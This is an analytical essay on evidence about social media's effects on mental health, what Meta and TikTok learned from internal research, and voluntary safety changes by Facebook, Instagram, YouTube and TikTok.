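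Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, studied what happens when a whole community takes up a product, which experiments where individuals quit cannot show. Facebook opened to one American college after another between February 2004 and September 2006. Using its arrival dates at 775 colleges and a national survey of student health, the researchers compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that were still waiting. This comparison cancels out lasting differences between colleges and the effects of national events, but it assumes that the two groups of colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend.

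Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers equate this with a rise in depression from 25% of students to 27%, or 200 more students with depression at a college of 10,000.

### How a small average can hide severe harm

A small average effect does not mean that every user suffers a little. Suppose that 95 of 100 users feel no effect at all and that the other five get worse by 1.2 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 12th percentile. The average loss is then:

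(95 × 0 + 5 × 1.2) ÷ 100 = 0.06 standard deviations

This is the same size as the Facebook effect in the 2025 study. If other users benefit, the harmed minority can be larger still. If 30 of 100 users gain 0.2, ten lose 1.2 and the rest are unaffected, the average loss is again 0.06.

The arithmetic shows only that severe harm is possible. The average would be the same if all 100 users lost exactly 0.06. Some of them would still cross a clinical threshold, so if 10% of people counted as ill before, about 11% would afterwards. But the newly ill would all have been close to the threshold already, and the product would have made them only slightly worse. A rise in the number of depressed people can therefore reflect a few severe injuries, many slight ones, or a mixture.

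The college study offers the best evidence that some of the harm is severe. Braghieri and colleagues used fixed characteristics such as age and gender to predict which students were most prone to mental illness. Facebook's arrival affected these students most, and among them it also increased depression diagnoses and the use of psychotherapy and antidepressants. These outcomes are harder to dismiss than a slightly lower score on a mood survey, although they were self-reported.

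In the 2025 deactivation study, women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. The effect in every other group was less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. The result for young women fits the common worry about Instagram, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and a search through many subgroups will usually turn up an apparent effect by chance.

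The same study provides some evidence that Facebook does not badly harm a minority of its users. If the five users in the example had all been in the initially unhappier half, leaving Facebook would have helped that half by 0.12 standard deviations and the other half not at all. An experiment of this size would probably have detected such a gap, but Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between happier and unhappier users, or between heavy and light ones. The smaller 2020 experiment did find larger benefits for people who were initially less happy. A badly harmed minority may still exist, but neither low mood nor heavy use clearly identifies it.

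The experiment may also have missed users who could not bear to leave Instagram. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and they had to be willing to give up their accounts for $25 a week.

### Teenagers

All the experiments described so far that measured well-being studied adults, while the lawsuits mostly concern people who began using the products as children. The debate about teenagers relies much more on surveys and national trends.

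The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that social media and smartphones are a major cause of the rise in adolescent mental illness. Depression among American teenagers began to rise in the early 2010s, as smartphones became common, and rose most steeply among girls. Several other countries saw similar trends at about the same time, which makes a purely American cause less likely. Girls who use social media heavily also report more depression than girls who use it lightly. Haidt, who set out the case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), adds that experiments on individuals miss most of the damage, because a girl who quits alone still lives among classmates who are on their phones, and she may feel excluded.

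The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature*, replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found mostly small, mixed or non-existent ones. She also suggested that causation may run the other way, with young people who already have mental health problems using social media more, or differently. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski made the best-known statistical case for small effects in 2019, when they analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in thousands of defensible ways. They concluded that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and that its link with well-being was only slightly more negative than that of eating potatoes.

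Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues objected that this analysis combined social media with television and computer games, and girls with boys. Narrower analyses, such as those of social media use among girls, give larger associations. They also argued that measuring effects by the percentage of variation explained makes important ones look trivial.

They were right on that point. Explaining 0.4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004). A teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation above the average would have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations below it, which is close to the effect of leaving Facebook in the 2025 experiment. The two numbers measure different things, so their agreement may be a coincidence. But the sceptics' result, which many people took to show a negligible effect, is about as large as an effect that other researchers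 reported as an improvement in people's emotional state.

Surveys are poor evidence of cause and effect. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to their own participants, the results differed unpredictably from those of the experiment and sometimes pointed in the wrong direction. That should reduce confidence in the surveys on both sides. It leaves Haidt's argument about whole communities largely intact, because the college study and students' willingness to pay for everyone to leave both suggest that collective effects matter. But that evidence comes from college students, and younger users may be more vulnerable, though how much more is largely a guess. In later work on British survey data, Orben herself found that the link between social media use and lower life satisfaction a year later was clearest at certain ages, including 11 to 13 for girls.

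### Are particular features to blame?

There is good evidence that recommender systems increase use. Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter (2025), in *For you vs. for everyone*, found that TikTok users whose feeds were no longer personalized opened the app less often, spent less time in it, regulated their use better and enjoyed it less. The Star's *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023) reported a similar drop in time spent on Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, moved X users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one for seven weeks, and their engagement rose.

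More use does not always mean more harm. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive only if people who could choose in advance would prefer not to have it, and engaging if they would keep it. TikTok's personalised feed seems to be both, since people without it had more control but less fun. A court or legislature that judged features only by time spent would treat addictive and engaging features alike.

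Researchers have recently begun to alter feeds and measure the effects on mental health as well as use. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of adult volunteers for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts, demoting insults or adding reliable news. Political hostility fell slightly, but well-being did not change. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so these changes would have cost the companies very little. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people scroll on their phones.

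Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid rude and hostile posts from some of their 664 participants for six weeks. Those participants became more anxious and depressed, by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. The group with hostile posts hidden also reported more loneliness, and the researchers suspect that people can learn what their friends care about even from unpleasant posts. The sample was small and the result needs repeating. If it is confirmed, a company that removed the nastiest content in good faith could make some of its users feel worse.

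Neither experiment tested infinite scroll or autoplay, the features that lawyers most often blame. *Can't Stop* (2026) came closer. For a week, its researchers used three kinds of interruption on 104 people as they scrolled through short videos, and recorded how long they took to stop. This is a useful test of what helps people stop scrolling, but the study was far too small and short to detect an effect on depression.

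The college study also complicates claims about design, because the Facebook that reached colleges between 2004 and 2006 had no news feed, infinite scroll or autoplaying video. Braghieri and colleagues found no significant sign that students were harmed by losing control of their internet use. The harm they found was greatest among students with more reason to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus or came from poorer families. So the best evidence of serious harm concerns a product without the features now on trial. Those features may have made the harm worse by keeping people on the app longer or showing them more enviable strangers, but none of these experiments measured whether they did.

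### How much of the first premise survives

Research has not fully established that addictive design harms its users. The evidence for compulsive use among adults is strong, and the evidence for a small average loss of well-being is fairly good. The rise in diagnoses and treatment at colleges makes serious harm to a minority more likely than not, but the size of that minority is unknown. The claim that young users suffer most is plausible but poorly tested, and there is even less support for the claim that particular features injure them. These studies also leave out other harms alleged in the lawsuits, such as the sexual exploitation of children, which would be serious whatever well-being surveys found.

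If addictive design did certain and enormous harm, a company that did nothing was reckless, and its inaction shows a great deal about how it weighs safety against revenue. Inaction shows less if the harm was small for most people and uncertain for the rest, because a reasonable company might also have waited for better evidence. The argument about AI companies can still be made in that case, but it depends on whether social media companies had better evidence than outsiders did, which makes their internal research more important than any of the published studies.

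## What the companies knew and when

The claim that social media companies knew about the harm can mean that a researcher inside a company found evidence of it, that a warning based on that evidence reached someone with the power to change the product, or that this person believed the warning. A researcher's chat message doesn't show what the chief executive believed, though campaigners often quote one as if it did. A company with tens of thousands of employees will include people with very different beliefs about its products. Belief is the hardest of the three to document, because executives seldom write it down and some had reasonable grounds for doubt, given how mixed the published research was.

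If a finding never left the research team, the company's inaction is better evidence that it handles bad news poorly than that it puts revenue ahead of safety.

Most of the evidence concerns Meta, which employed many social scientists to study its users but could not keep their files private. In November 2025, lawyers for six school districts filed *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that quotes hundreds of internal documents. It has about twelve pages on Meta's knowledge of harm, seven on TikTok's, six on Snap's and three on YouTube's. These page counts may reflect the amount of research each company did on its users as much as the amount of harm it caused.

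### The Instagram slides

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal (2021) published findings from internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. The most famous finding, from a 2019 slide, was "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". A March 2020 presentation that researchers posted on an internal message board put the figure at 32%.

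The survey behind the 2019 slide asked Instagram users in six countries whether they had had various difficult experiences in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Some of those who said yes then answered follow-up questions about one experience, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no effect. The districts' lawyers describe this as a survey of 22,410 users, but according to Facebook's notes in *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points either way on a figure of 32%.

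The company's head of research replied within two weeks. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021) wrote that the "one in three" were a third of the girls who already had body image problems, not of all girls. Of the same group, 22% said Instagram had made the problem better and 45.5% said it had made no difference. On the other 11 issues in the survey, more girls said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt. Among those who had felt lonely, 51% said it had helped and 13% said it had made things worse. Another widely quoted slide, on which teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, came from focus groups with 40 teenagers, all already struggling in some way.

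These corrections are sound, and many people misstated the "one in three" figure. But the company also used the survey to argue that Instagram helps many troubled teenagers, even though it conceded that the survey could not measure cause and effect. If users can't reliably judge how an app affected them, the survey is no better as evidence of benefit than of harm.

The slides are therefore weak evidence of harm but better evidence of what executives had heard. The newspaper reported that a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg cited the research. According to the districts' brief, Zuckerberg was told by email in 2018 that 5% of Facebook users suffered severely from comparing themselves with others, and 40% mildly. A later internal survey of more than 50,000 people found that 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their appearance with that of others on Instagram. So a warning about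 social comparison reached Zuckerberg, though none of this establishes that he thought Instagram was the cause.

After the leak, the company added critical notes to almost every slide of two of the presentations, gave them to Congress, and published them. The researchers resented the notes. One wrote that the company was trying to discredit the work so thoroughly that it would be as if nothing had leaked.

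### Béjar's survey and his email

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015. He returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team in 2019, after seeing strangers harass his teenage daughter on the app. The Record reported that the team surveyed about 238,000 users on their bad experiences in the previous seven days. Among users aged 13 to 15, 21.8% said they had been a target of bullying and 39.4% had compared themselves unfavourably with others. The researchers first found that 24.4% had received unwanted sexual advances, but later revised this to 13%.

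On October 5, 2021, Béjar emailed the results to Zuckerberg and other senior leaders. As he recounts in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told them that 51% of users had a bad experience on Instagram in a given week, that 1% of those people reported the content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. At those rates, about one in 5,000 people who had a bad experience would get the content removed.

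Béjar's email is the best-documented warning in the record, because its date, recipients and numbers are all known. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, expressed sympathy for his daughter. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg, who had always answered Béjar before, did not reply. It is hard to infer what Zuckerberg believed from his silence, because Haugen was testifying to the Senate the day Béjar sent the email, and Zuckerberg may have had legal reasons not to discuss harm in writing.

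Meta publicly reported a different measure, called prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the two kinds of data were different and did not conflict, according to The Hill's *Former Meta staffer’s allegations renew calls for kids online safety bill*. He was right, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one view in 2,000 is of a rule-breaking post, a prevalence of 0.05%, and a teenager sees 2,000 posts a week. The chance of seeing at least one such post is:

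1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Both figures would be accurate, but a parent would want to know the second. Prevalence also leaves out harm that breaks no rule. In Béjar's earlier work at Facebook, about half of the posts and messages behind teenagers' most intense bad experiences looked harmless to outsiders. He complained that executives answered questions about distress with statistics about rule-breaking, and Stone's reply did not address that complaint.

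### Project Mercury

In late 2019, Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to test whether the company's products changed people's well-being. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, they planned to ask a random group to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as usual. They considered the design much better than those of existing outside studies.

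In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then called off the project, and staff attributed the results to "the existing media narrative around the company". The public learned of this in November 2025 from a Reuters report on the districts' filing, which Insurance Journal carried as *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*.

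People who know they have quit may indeed report feeling better because they expect to, a flaw the study shares with the published experiments by Allcott and colleagues. But the design had this flaw from the start. Not everyone in the company accepted the explanation. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who led Meta's policy work, asked whether the company could attribute the whole effect to media coverage. One employee told colleagues that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another asked whether, if bad results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that had kept quiet about cigarettes.

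Clegg's question is about the closest the documents come to showing what an executive believed. It establishes that Clegg, a senior executive, knew of the result and doubted the official reason for dismissing it, but not that he thought Facebook was making people ill.

The phrase "buried evidence" overstates how secret the result was. Outside researchers had already reported that quitting Facebook for four weeks slightly improved well-being, and the districts' lawyers give only the direction of Meta's result, not its size. In the autumn of 2020, Meta also took part in the much larger deactivation experiment around the US election, whose results it could not block. Meta can be faulted for abandoning a better test, which it had the means to run, after the pilot gave an unwelcome result.

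That December, senators asked Facebook in writing whether it could determine if greater use among teenage girls correlated with depression or with anxiety. It answered "No" to both. The districts' lawyers call this a lie. The answer may have been narrowly true, since the lawyers do not claim that the Mercury pilot studied teenage girls. But it was misleading, because Facebook's own researchers had recorded a year earlier that young people openly blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression.

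### TikTok on compulsive use

The best-known TikTok documents became public by accident. More than a dozen attorneys general sued the company in October 2024, and Kentucky's office failed to black out parts of its complaint properly. Kentucky Public Radio recovered the hidden text, and NPR reported on it. TikTok's own research linked compulsive use to poorer memory, weaker analytical skills, less empathy, more anxiety, and interference with sleep, work and school. The company also calculated that a user forms a habit after watching 260 videos, which the state's investigators estimated could take less than 35 minutes.

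TikTok replied that the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. The objection has some force. The research described a correlation, so anxious people may use TikTok more. The 260-video figure marks the point at which people are likely to keep coming back, which any app developer would want to know, and the word "addiction" came from Kentucky's investigators. Context would do less to soften the remark of an unnamed TikTok executive, who said that the power of the company's algorithm kept children from sleeping, eating, moving around the room and looking people in the eye. The remark shows that the executive believed the product displaced ordinary life, whether or not it caused any illness.

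### The files unsealed in 2025

The districts' filing also described a series of Meta studies of addiction and of people's control over their own use.

| Year | What Meta's researchers did | Main result | Executives whom the districts' lawyers name as hearing of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | An intern surveyed 1,300 Facebook users and built a model | The team could call nearly 200,000 people addicted | Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, who turned down a meeting |
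| 2018 | Surveyed 20,000 US Facebook users and matched their answers to a month of activity | 3.1% had severe problematic use and 55% had mild | Zuckerberg and Sandberg |
| 2019 | Surveyed 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use | None |
| 2022 | Surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians | 85% of those in the US thought social media could be addictive | None |
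| 2023 | Began following 4,000 US teenagers through a school year | 28% found it hard to control their use of Instagram | None |

Under the researchers' later definition, people had problematic use if they lacked control over their Facebook use or felt guilty about it, and also suffered in sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. Both had to happen "very often" or "all the time". The researchers had changed the questions and added other countries, so the rise from 3.1% to 12.5% does not mean that the problem quadrupled in a year. The clinicians' view is informative but indirect, since they mostly meet people who are already unwell.

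The 2018 survey matters most, because it was large and its results went directly to the two most senior executives. Asked about it under oath years later, Zuckerberg agreed that 3% of billions of people was "a lot of people". Meta's researchers published a paper on the subject, but it gave 3.1% as an upper bound on problematic use in the United States and left out the 55% with mild problems. If mild regret about Facebook is not a problem worth reporting, then 3.1% was the estimate, and calling it an upper bound made the problem sound smaller than the researchers had found.

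Meta dismissed the allegations in the filing as "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". That is a fair answer to some of the most quoted lines, such as a chat in which a researcher called Instagram a drug and its staff "basically pushers", and added that Mosseri had "freaked out" at a mention of dopamine. The chat contains one employee's opinion and hearsay about Mosseri. The reply is weaker against surveys with a stated method and sample size, because Meta could supply the missing context by publishing them in full.

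A month before the filing, Reuters disclosed another internal Meta study, from the 2023–24 school year. *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) reports that teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw about three times as much "eating disorder adjacent" material as other teenagers did. The posts may have made them feel worse, or the recommender system may have shown them more because they already lingered on such posts. Either way, Meta's researchers had found that Instagram showed more of this material to the teenagers it was most likely to hurt.

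### Executives on the witness stand

The 2026 trials let lawyers ask executives directly what they had known. In Los Angeles in February, a lawyer pressed Mosseri on why Instagram had kept features that its own researchers had flagged as harmful to teenagers (Bloomberg Law, *Instagram Boss Grilled at Trial Over Profit Versus Youth Safety*, 2026). Mosseri told the jury that he could hardly imagine a case in which "prioritizing safety isn't good for revenue" (Fortune, 2026). If he believed that, he had no reason to ignore a warning he found convincing, so the warnings either did not convince him or did not reach him.

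In August, four states took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, and called Béjar as their first witness. He testified that engineers had good ideas for showing young people less eating disorder content, but that internal review reduced them to "a little pebble that didn't make a difference" (Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026)). He also said safety was "not a meaningful priority" (Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026)). Béjar knew the company well, but he left in 2021 and has campaigned against it since, so his testimony is strongest on the years he worked there.

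Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told the same jury it was not in dispute that some children under 13 lie about their age to get onto the apps and that some teenagers struggle to manage their time there. By 2026, Meta openly accepted that some young users had trouble controlling their use, a problem its researchers had been measuring since at least 2018.

Mosseri testified on August 25. The states' lawyers showed the jury a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting critical information about teen safety before it reached him (MLex, 2026). Other messages, about edits to a presentation on young people's well-being, mentioned "litigation risk" and the wish to avoid "more facebook files", a reference to the Haugen leak (Daily Journal, *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns*, 2026). Mosseri said it was "news to me"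 that staff had limited what he saw (Bell, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, 2026), and he denied ever encouraging people to bring him less information (The Jerusalem Post).

Meta settled with the states the next day, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*, so Zuckerberg never testified in Oakland and the jury never decided whether Meta had deceived the public. The judge had not decided that either. In her *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she declined to rule on particular statements because neither side had identified them.

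The claim that the companies knew holds for some harms but not others. Meta's leaders knew that many people used its products more than they wanted to, and they had received a clear warning that bullying and sexual advances were common among young teenagers. There is much less evidence that they believed Instagram was causing mental illness. Zuckerberg denied in February 2026 that anyone had proven this, and none of these documents shows him saying otherwise in private. It is more accurate to say that Meta had reason to worry about mental illness and passed up a good chance to find out. There is less evidence about TikTok, and less still about Snap and YouTube.

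### The cost of knowing

A company that studies the harm it does creates evidence against itself. *Mountains of Evidence*, a post on Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, introduces two catalogues of research on social media's harms to adolescents and notes that some of the strongest evidence comes from Meta. A rival that never asked its users whether they felt worse would have produced no such evidence for the catalogues to include.

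Some invented numbers show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a study has a 20% chance of finding serious harm, and such a finding has a 50% chance of reaching court, where it would add $500 million to what the company pays. The expected legal cost of running the study is then 0.2 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $50 million, probably far more than the study itself would cost. The incentive would disappear if courts made companies pay just as much for harms that a reasonable study would have found, because skipping the study would then save nothing.

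The law can give companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. The US children's privacy law applies to a general-audience service only when the company actually knows that a user is under 13. Béjar told the Oakland jury that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to such children (Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who studied virtual reality, described a commercial reason as well. He told the Senate that a research director had said Meta would probably have to remove a large number of accounts if it had better data on age.

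The 2021 leak seems to have made Meta more guarded about its research. Mosseri testified that Instagram then moved sensitive research on teenagers into a single team and let fewer employees see it. George Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that he was told the team existed mainly to protect the company in lawsuits, according to The Journal, a Colorado newspaper. Sattizahn (2025) gives the most serious account in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*. He wrote that after Haugen's disclosures lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he produced, ruled out some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and told researchers who objected that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes".

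Meta denies that its lawyers edited results. It says it has approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, and has never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13. Its spokeswoman said the critics had "stitched together" examples to fit a false narrative. Cayce Savage, another former researcher, rejects that charge in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025). Sattizahn does not dispute that the studies exist, and says he and fellow whistleblowers carried out many of them. He objects that lawyers shaped what the studies could find.

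Both accounts are partly consistent with the files. Meta surveyed clinicians in 2022 and began following 4,000 teenagers in 2023, so the leak did not stop it from studying harm. But the districts' lawyers say it never published the results of the teenage study. The leak also cannot explain why Meta abandoned Project Mercury, because it did so a year before Haugen came forward. The later studies went ahead under closer legal control, and the people involved expected outsiders to read their messages one day. The 2023 study of teenagers began only after a legal dispute among senior leaders, and one employee asked colleagues not to shorten its name to MYST, because a cute acronym would make it sound more interesting if it leaked.

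## Safety changes made before anyone required them

The large platforms have all made safety changes that no law required. When Kentucky sued TikTok in 2024, the company replied that it had "voluntarily launched" several protections, including default screen-time limits, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. Such changes seem to conflict with the argument's third premise, which is that neither Meta nor its rivals did anything costly about known problems until someone compelled them. One of those problems was that many people used Facebook more than they wanted to, which Meta's leaders knew by 2018.

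A safety change counts as self-restraint if it reduced the company's revenue or the use of its product, and if the company made it before it was legally required. Self-restraint is harder to judge if the company faced a credible threat of scandal, lawsuit or legislation when it acted. A change made under such a threat may still be voluntary, but it shows little about how the company would behave without one.

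### Facebook's feed

In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook showed fewer viral videos in its feed. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2018 that this and other changes had cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook user growth slows*, 2018). Fortune (2018) reported a drop of about 5%.

That month Zuckerberg also announced a larger change to the feed, which would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over professionally made content, because research suggested that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being. He warned that the time people spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement would probably fall.

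Facebook therefore made changes that reduced use of its platform before any law required them, though it was under heavy criticism over Russian interference in the 2016 election. The changes did not clearly reduce its revenue, which was 47% higher in the quarter of the video cuts than a year earlier. AdExchanger (2018) reported that the average price of an ad rose by 43% and that Facebook's finance chief told investors the feed changes would not materially affect advertising revenue.

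Leaked documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) revealed a second motive, which was to keep people coming back. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new system gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as expected, but comments declined more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved.

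The point system also rewarded posts that started arguments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half. In spring 2020, Facebook removed part of the problem for posts about politics and health. It stopped favouring those that its software expected people to share and comment on through long chains of strangers. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, then proposed applying this to other subjects. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". (MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, by then the company's measure of engagement.)

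After a mob attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook went further and announced tests that would show people less political content (Stepanov and Gupta 2021, *Political Content in Feeds*). That August, the company began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts, and in July 2022 it extended the change worldwide. Facebook understated the change in its announcement. According to an internal document quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, the company had removed those predictions from the ranking of such posts entirely, and use of Facebook fell as a result.

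This is the best example in the platforms' record of a company accepting a loss to make a voluntary change. Facebook's researchers had argued for years that making the service less viral would do more good than judging posts one by one, and the company eventually reduced virality for a whole category of content. It had some commercial reason to, since users had been telling it that they wanted less politics.

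The company also tested a harsher demotion of sensitive subjects, but Zuckerberg ended it by June 2022 because of its drawbacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. People used Facebook less and were less satisfied. Engagement with established news outlets fell by 40% to 60%, while less trustworthy outlets gained. Even a company that cared only about safety might have abandoned that version.

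### Hidden like counts

By late 2019, Instagram was testing a version that hid the number of likes on other people's posts. Users could still see the count on their own. The company hoped to make teenagers less anxious about likes and, according to internal documents, to show that it "cares about wellbeing". *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023) reconstructs the project, code-named Daisy, from the files that Frances Haugen leaked.

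The change reduced Instagram's revenue by an estimated 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. People saw about as many ads but clicked on fewer. They also cared less about likes and described good effects on themselves and others, though they found it harder to spot popular posts. The researchers tentatively recommended launching it on Instagram in March 2020, but acknowledged that their evidence did not strongly support this and that the decision was "a judgment call". They advised against launching it on Facebook, where teenagers were only about 5% of users.

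The March launch did not happen. A later document discussed whether to go ahead with adjustments or block the change because it missed commercial targets. In May 2021, Instagram offered hidden like counts as a setting that users had to turn on. The company explained that some people had found the change helpful and others annoying.

That is a fair reason to offer a choice, but Instagram could have hidden the counts by default and let people bring them back. An internal Meta document of August 2021 recorded how much the default mattered. When users had to turn the setting on, 0.72% of them hid the counts, and when it was already on, 35% left it that way. If the lost revenue was proportional to the number of people with hidden counts, the two versions would have cost Instagram roughly:

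hidden by default: 1.0% × 0.35 = 0.35% of revenue

hidden by choice: 1.0% × 0.0072 ≈ 0.007% of revenue

Instagram chose the version that reached almost nobody, which cost the company almost nothing. The full version's benefit was modest and uncertain, so the retreat from it is weak evidence that the company disregarded a serious harm. It is better evidence that a small loss could hold up a safety change. Around the same time, Zuckerberg rejected a proposal to disable beauty filters that several senior executives supported, including Instagram head Adam Mosseri.

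### YouTube's borderline videos

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, such as videos promoting miracle cures or claiming that the Earth is flat. The videos stayed on the site, where people could still find them by searching or subscribing. By December the company had made more than 30 changes to reduce these recommendations, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. In the United States, people were spending 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe to.

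Outside researchers confirmed a large fall in YouTube's recommendations of conspiracy videos, followed by a partial rebound. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) tracked recommendations on news and information channels from October 2018 to February 2020. The share that were conspiracy videos shrank from April 2019 and reached a low of about 3% around the start of June. After adjusting for the popularity of the starting videos, the researchers found that conspiracy recommendations then became more common again, but ended up 40% rarer than when YouTube announced the change. The company measured viewing time and the researchers measured recommendations, so both figures may be right.

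*YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found that after YouTube demoted conspiracy videos, people shared fewer of them on Twitter and Reddit, but Reddit users shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels in general.

YouTube gave up very little for this result. It estimated that borderline material made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched. Even if the share had been a full 1%, all of it had come through these recommendations, and nobody had watched anything else instead, a 70% cut would have reduced viewing by only 0.7%. The company's rules already kept advertising off many of these videos, and YouTube said in a later account of the policy that "Responsibility is good for business". MediaPost's *YouTube Tries To Reduce Spread of 'Borderline Content,' Misinformation* (2019) noted that the announcement followed reports by BuzzFeed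 News and The Atlantic on how recommendations led viewers to fringe content. The change did some good, but it reveals little about what YouTube would do if a safety measure required a large sacrifice.

### Instagram for children and TikTok's hour

In September 2021, Instagram paused its plans to build a version for children under 13. The Wall Street Journal had begun publishing Haugen's documents two weeks earlier, and 44 attorneys general had already urged the company to abandon the idea. In an internal message that Courthouse News quoted, Mosseri wrote that these children already lied about their age to get onto Instagram, and that the company wanted them to start on a suitable version and move to the full one later.

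When Instagram paused its plan for a separate children's app, it gave up possible growth but no existing users. It is unclear whether the pause made children safer. An internal report estimated that 4 million Americans under 13 were on Instagram in 2015, including roughly 30% of all 10- to 12-year-olds, and the pause did nothing for children like them. A separate app might have drawn them away from the adult one, or it might have attracted many others who would otherwise have waited to join.

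In March 2023 TikTok introduced its best-known safety feature for teenagers, a default limit of 60 minutes a day that users under 18 could easily bypass or turn off. TikTok's own experiment, disclosed in Kentucky's complaint, found that the limit reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107 (about 1.4%). The optional limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by more than ten times as much, though the participants were adult volunteers who had help setting them.

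According to the complaint, TikTok's first measure of success for the screen-time prompt was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and reducing screen time was not one of the measures. The company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by *more* than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day, and an executive approved the prompt on condition that it barely affected the company's core metrics. Companies routinely limit the losses they will accept from an experiment, but TikTok's limit applied to the reduction in use that the prompt was supposed to achieve. Several states were already investigating the company when it launched the prompt.

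### Teen Accounts and the outside tests

In September 2024, Instagram began moving all teenagers into Teen Accounts. These are private by default, restrict who can message the user, filter sensitive material, mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and show a reminder to leave the app after an hour. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta was then fighting lawsuits from dozens of states, and it announced the accounts just before a House committee took up a bill on children's online safety.

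Unlike the option to hide likes, these protections apply to teenagers who never change their settings. A private account is also harder for strangers to find and follow, which could reduce use. Meta has not published figures showing whether use fell.

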